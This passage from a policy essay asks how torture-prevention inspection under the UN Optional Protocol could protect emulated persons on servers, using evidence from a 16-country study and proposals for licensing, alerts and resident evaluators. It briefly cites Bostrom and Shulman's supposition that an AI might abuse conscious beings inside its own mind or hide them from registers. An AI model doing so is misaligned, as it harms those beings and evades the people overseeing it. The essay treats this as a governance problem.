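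If the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture had made the visit, it would send its report to the government in confidence and ask for a written reply within six months, which an instance would experience as 50 years. In 2024 the Subcommittee sent seven reports and received four replies, from Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Türkiye. None of these governments asked it to publish the reply.

Governments are more willing to publish the reports themselves. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had sent 95 reports, of which 58 were public, according to UN Geneva. A State that publishes its report gains access to a special fund that helps carry out the recommendations. In 2025 the fund awarded just over $400,000 to 16 projects, an average of about $25,000 each. That is a small incentive for State A if it earns far more in tax from an operator that wants the report kept secret.

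### The one sanction

If a State refuses to cooperate, or to improve the situation in light of the recommendations, the Subcommittee can ask the Committee against Torture to act under article 16(4). After hearing the State, the Committee can decide, by a majority of its members, to make a public statement or publish the Subcommittee's report, but it cannot impose fines.

The first case was the UN Committee against Torture's *Decision adopted by the Committee on the requests relating to Nicaragua* (2022). The Subcommittee had visited Nicaragua in 2014. According to Scoop's *Nicaragua*, the government later refused to explain what it had done about the recommendations, turned down a visit planned for 2023 and ignored repeated requests for a meeting. ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, reported that the Committee agreed to publish the findings, by then eight years old, in the hope of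 a "preventive effect".

A public statement would embarrass State A more than the company, which is not a party to the treaty and takes no part in the dialogue. Clients might leave if they read that their emulated workers could not call a lawyer, but an operator with few competitors, or with clients who do not care, could ignore the statement. The recommendations would bind the company only if State A turned them into law or conditions for staying in business.

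Lawyers can also use a mechanism's findings in court. A prisoner named Roth complained to the European Court of Human Rights about repeated random strip searches in Germany, and his lawyers submitted a report in which the German national mechanism had criticised such searches at Straubing prison. As Heintze recounts, the court found degrading treatment and awarded him 12,000 euros. A lawyer for an instance could use a mechanism's published findings in the same way if State A's courts let an emulated person sue. The German government had to pay because its own prison had carried out the searches. In a case about a private company, the lawyer would need a domestic law to sue under, or have to show that State A had failed to protect the instance.

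Many governments act on recommendations that nobody can enforce. Alan Mitchell, president of the European committee that visits places of detention, told a journalist who asked about a binding charter for prisons that he saw no need for one. But according to The Brussels Times, the committee's latest annual report draws attention to long-standing recommendations that governments have not carried out. Austria's inspectors report that institutions can correct some faults quickly, while systemic ones take a great deal of patience. The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute's *Study on enhancing the impact of National Preventive Mechanisms published* warns that both inspectors and institutions may succumb to "monitoring fatigue" if visits change nothing.

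### Evidence from 16 countries

*Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) is the most ambitious attempt to measure what prevents torture. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley worked with local researchers to study the years 1985 to 2014 in 16 countries: Argentina, Chile, Ethiopia, Georgia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kyrgyzstan, Norway, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Tunisia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (Petersen, 2018) summarises the book and disputes parts of it. Petersen is a doctor and a former vice-chair of the Subcommittee, so he has first-hand knowledge of monitoring and some stake in its reputation.

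Carver and Handley sorted preventive measures into four groups: safeguards in detention, prosecution of torturers, handling of complaints, and monitoring. They scored law and practice separately, which gave eight indices. Each item earned 0 to 2 points based on how well it met international standards. They also gave every country a yearly torture score, with 0 to 3 points for frequency, one more if torture occurred throughout the country, and another if it was severe.

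Each of the eight indices, taken alone, was associated with less torture. Detention practice had by far the strongest link, followed by prosecution practice and then monitoring practice. When the researchers controlled for democracy, conflict, national income and population, only detention practice still had a nearly consistent link. Training, which did not form a group of its own, had a significant but modest link with less torture. Teaching police investigators and doctors their professional skills did more than human rights courses.

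On these results, officers' daily practices matter more than visits. But the study provides little evidence about the Optional Protocol itself. APT notes that Carver and Handley did not set out to evaluate the bodies working under it, and that only two of the countries had a functioning national mechanism during part of the period. APT still concludes that monitoring has a clear effect on torture. That seems too confident, since the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

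Petersen objects to ranking the measures because one can work by improving another. Monitors may persuade a police force to let detainees see a lawyer, and the improvement counts as better detention practice. The monitoring scores rose far more than any others during the period, while torture declined. This is a plausible defence of visits, but a government that was becoming less brutal might have admitted monitors and reformed its police at the same time.

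His best example is Georgia, where monitors visited police stations in certain areas every week and police torture fell dramatically. No other country in the study had such intensive monitoring, so weak or sporadic visits elsewhere diluted Georgia's result in the overall figures. Georgia also promoted an anti-torture law and educated officials and the public during those years, so nobody can say how much of the fall the visits caused.

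Petersen also criticises the torture score. A few cases of severe torture across a whole country receive three points (one each for frequency, spread and severity), and so does routine but less severe torture in half the country. A police force that replaced beatings with methods that leave no marks could therefore improve its score without treating detainees much better. The study also left out ill-treatment below the level of torture, which Petersen considers hard to separate from torture in practice.

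Later research has turned to national mechanisms. In *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms*, Carver and Handley (2020) concede that the effects of human rights reporting usually come so long afterwards that they are hard to measure, but they argue that inspectors' work can be assessed systematically and propose a method.

### What would carry over to servers

The practices associated with less torture in the 2016 study have possible counterparts on a server. The second and third columns of the table are inferences.

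| Practice in detention | Possible counterpart | How far the finding might carry over |
|---|---|---|
| No unofficial detention | No instance outside the register | Well, since nobody can help a person who is on no list |
| Telling the family where a detainee is | Alerting a lawyer or relative whenever an instance starts, moves or stops | Well, if that person answers quickly enough |
| Recording interrogations | Logging every edit and reset | Well, if the company cannot rewrite the log |
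| Prompt appearance before a judge | A judge's approval before a forced edit | Partly, since a hearing the next day comes 100 days later for her |
| Medical examination | An expert's comparison of saved states | Poorly, since no doctor has a baseline for an emulated mind |
| Less reliance on confessions | None | Hardly at all, since the company wants work from her |

Much of the torture that Carver and Handley studied was done mainly to get confessions. In Kyrgyzstan it increased towards the end of each month, when police struggled to meet their monthly targets for solved crimes. After experienced Soviet investigators left Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, their successors did not know how to solve crimes and resorted to torture. A company selling an instance's labour has a different motive but may be similarly tempted as a deadline approaches. Inspectors might detect this by comparing the dates of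 forced edits with the deadlines in clients' contracts.

The harms most likely on a server, such as isolation, repetition and unwanted edits, may count as ill-treatment rather than torture. The study's figures exclude much ill-treatment. A measure that reduced beatings in police stations may not reduce loneliness in a simulated flat.

The Georgian result would be difficult to reproduce for emulated persons because it depends on monitors often visiting the places where officers work. An officer who expects monitors every week may hesitate to hit anyone, and Petersen thinks that monitors normally deter torture only if they come very often. The company's engineers work in State C and might never meet an inspector from State A. An instance also runs faster than a human, so inspectors would have to arrive every hour and 40 minutes for their visits to be as frequent by its clock as the Georgian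 visits were by a prisoner's.

Some safeguards might work better on a server than in a police station. An officer can switch off a camera or forget to call a lawyer, but State A could require software that blocks any edit to an instance until a second person approves it. If the software is sound, this safeguard works between inspections, which fits the study's finding that daily practice matters most.

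### Too few inspectors, and the wrong skills

The inspection system could hardly visit servers often with the people and money it has. The Subcommittee planned eight country visits for 2025 but could not make half of them because the UN was short of cash. It postponed the visits to Burundi, France and Mexico, and paid for the Mexican one partly out of savings. Its 2026 programme had those three countries plus Paraguay, Rwanda and Sri Lanka, according to Scoop.

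European inspectors have been busier. The European committee made 22 country visits in 2025, 14 of them at short notice or for a particular purpose, and inspected 181 places, counting only the main kinds of place. Austria's mechanism, which made 423 visits, still had to appeal to parliament for resources, the International Ombudsman Institute reports. But 17 of the 96 States parties had not designated a national mechanism, according to the totals in APT's *Base de datos OPCAT*.

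Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above about 1 megawatt. If the Subcommittee visited only data centres, at its 2024 pace of about 170 places a year, it would need eight years to visit each one once at the low estimate and 176 years at the high one. If all 79 national mechanisms were as active as Austria's, they would make about 33,000 visits a year, enough to visit each of 30,000 data centres about once, but they would have almost no time left for human detainees. Most of these buildings would hold no emulated persons, and many are in countries outside the treaty, so inspectors would need a good way to narrow the list.

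They would also need colleagues with different expertise, since the treaty calls for members who know justice, policing or prisons. States were slow to nominate candidates for the October 2026 election. The GQUAL Campaign found only six nominations for the 13 seats by mid-July, although the number later rose to 22. The new terms begin in January 2027, and the other 12 seats come up for election in 2028.

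Article 13(3) would let the Subcommittee bring a computing expert on a visit without waiting for one to be elected as a member. At least two members must conduct each visit, and they may take experts from a roster that States and UN offices help to compile. No State may propose more than five of its own nationals. The experts must have experience "in the fields covered by the present Protocol", and a government could argue that chip design is not one of them. The field is more sensibly read as the treatment of detainees, which inspectors could not understand on a server without help from someone who understands the software.

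Article 18(2) puts a more useful duty on States, to ensure that the experts of their national mechanism have the required capabilities and professional knowledge. If State A hosts emulated persons, this should include the ability to read a log or check an attestation. Article 18(3) obliges the State to provide the necessary resources. These matter because the people who know emulation software best would probably work for the operators, at salaries an ombudsman could not match. An inspector who hoped to work for an operator later might also inspect it less strictly.

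### Monitoring between visits

Since nobody could visit often enough, State A would need continuous monitoring. The simplest version would monitor the company's controls but not the instances' minds. Software would alert the national mechanism whenever the company reset, edited or deleted an instance, changed the speed ratio or cut the line to the inspectors. If an alert arrived at once and an official took three hours to act, the instance would have waited 12 and a half days. That is a long time, but much shorter than the century she would live between yearly visits.

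Continuous monitoring can also fatigue inspectors, through false alarms. The detector that Kimpson tested for undeclared work raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across the 3,000 chips that run the 30 instances, inspectors would receive about 340 false alarms an hour. They would need to combine the signals or look only at long disturbances, and an operator could then avoid detection by keeping its abuse short. Alerts about resets and edits should be more manageable, since the company has to take a specific action to trigger one.

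Monitoring software would also miss anything that nobody thought to measure. A visitor might learn in conversation that the instances are afraid of a particular engineer, or that no one has answered their requests for months. Inspectors would use the software to decide where and when to visit, but it would not replace the visits.

### A specialised inspectorate

The treaty lets a State have several national mechanisms, so State A could create one only for servers. That mechanism could hire engineers, psychologists and lawyers, learn how each operator's system works, and keep its staff long enough to build experience. As a national mechanism, it would also have the treaty's guarantees of independence and access.

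The staff of a small technical body might come from the few companies that make emulations and later return to them. They might also treat a person as a machine to audit, and miss things that a prison inspector would notice within minutes, such as an instance who looks at the operator's representative before she answers. Joint teams would help with this, as would a rule that the mechanism always include people who have inspected prisons or psychiatric hospitals.

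It is probably better for State A to leave penalties to a separate regulator, which would act when an operator ignored the inspectors' published recommendations. Letting the inspectorate impose fines would make the inspectors harder to ignore, but an engineer may talk less freely to somebody who can punish his employer.

### Licences that can be withdrawn safely

Licensing would provide the enforcement power that the Protocol lacks. State A could allow a company to run emulated persons only if it kept a register, used approved software, accepted a maximum speed ratio, let people transfer to another operator and admitted inspectors at any hour. A licence would also strengthen the legal case for visits, because it would show the State's consent to the confinement.

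Withdrawing a licence would be harder than granting one, because the company's 30 instances live on the machines the regulator would be shutting down. The threat to withdraw the licence would be as dangerous to them as to the company. State A should therefore be able to appoint an administrator to take over the software and keep everyone running, as governments sometimes do when a care home fails. Operators could fund this in advance by depositing enough money to run each instance until she finds a new host.

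The main objection to licensing is that honest operators would apply while bad ones would move abroad or hide. Rules for data centres could partly address this. If data centres could lawfully rent large amounts of computing only to tenants that had declared their work, an unlicensed operator would have to lie to the data centre as well as the State. But if emulation became cheap enough to run in a cellar, some operators would still escape licensing.

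### Evaluators who stay

An outside evaluator could also work at the company permanently. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. However, the proposal concerns the pace and dangers of AI development, and evaluators looking for dangerous systems would not necessarily notice mistreated ones.

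At the invented company, a resident evaluator should work in the State C office, where the engineers decide whom to edit. She would hear about plans before anyone carried them out, and the staff could get to know her well enough to confide in her. State A could make her presence there a condition of the licence even if State C had not joined the treaty. If the company only volunteered to host her, it could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. Someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluator, and she should leave after a few years, before she becomes friends with the engineers.

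A human evaluator would still live 100 times more slowly than the instances. An emulated evaluator could keep up with them, live among them, and might be the first to hear of a problem, but the company might be able to edit that evaluator.

### Searching private computers

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively put forward ideas that go much further than a licensing scheme. They think an advanced AI might commit "mind crime" by creating conscious beings inside its own mind and abusing them. Rules to protect such beings might have to restrict what an AI does in its private thoughts. More generally, they argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". They compare this with the services that protect children from abuse at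 home.

The comparison is good in that a child and an emulated person may both suffer where nobody else has a reason to look. But the proposal goes far beyond the Optional Protocol. It would cover a hobbyist's machine that the State didn't know about, and people missing from the company's register because they existed only inside an AI that the company had listed as ordinary software.

The objection is that a government able to search every powerful computer for hidden victims could also search them for dissidents, trade secrets and private letters. The intrusion would be worse for emulated persons, because their thoughts are on the machine too. The searches would protect them from their operator but expose them to the State, and states have a worse record of torture than software companies.

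Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access to the machine. It would report only whether it found criminal activity, then erase its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be open so that everyone concerned could check how it works. The inspector resembles the sealed program for pain scores, and attestation could likewise confirm which code is running. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

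The idea answers part of the objection, because an inspector that forgets cannot gossip or blackmail anyone. But if it is clever enough to recognise abuse, it might be a person too, and wiping its memory after each inspection would be one of the practices that make emulated persons easy to mistreat. Its consent would matter, but an engineer could have designed it to agree.

A one-word report can also reveal a great deal if the government chooses the question, such as whether an instance holds a forbidden opinion. Bostrom and Shulman list other rules that might have to apply inside computers once most people and business are there, including laws on gambling, prostitution and drugs. Each might have its supporters, but together they would give the inspector general police powers and access to everyone's mind.

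State A could reduce the danger by searching only machines run by licensed operators and machines where power use, contracts or former staff give specific grounds for suspicion. A judge could approve each search outside the licensed sites, and the instances' lawyers could check the inspector's program before it runs. These limits would leave some people on private machines undiscovered.
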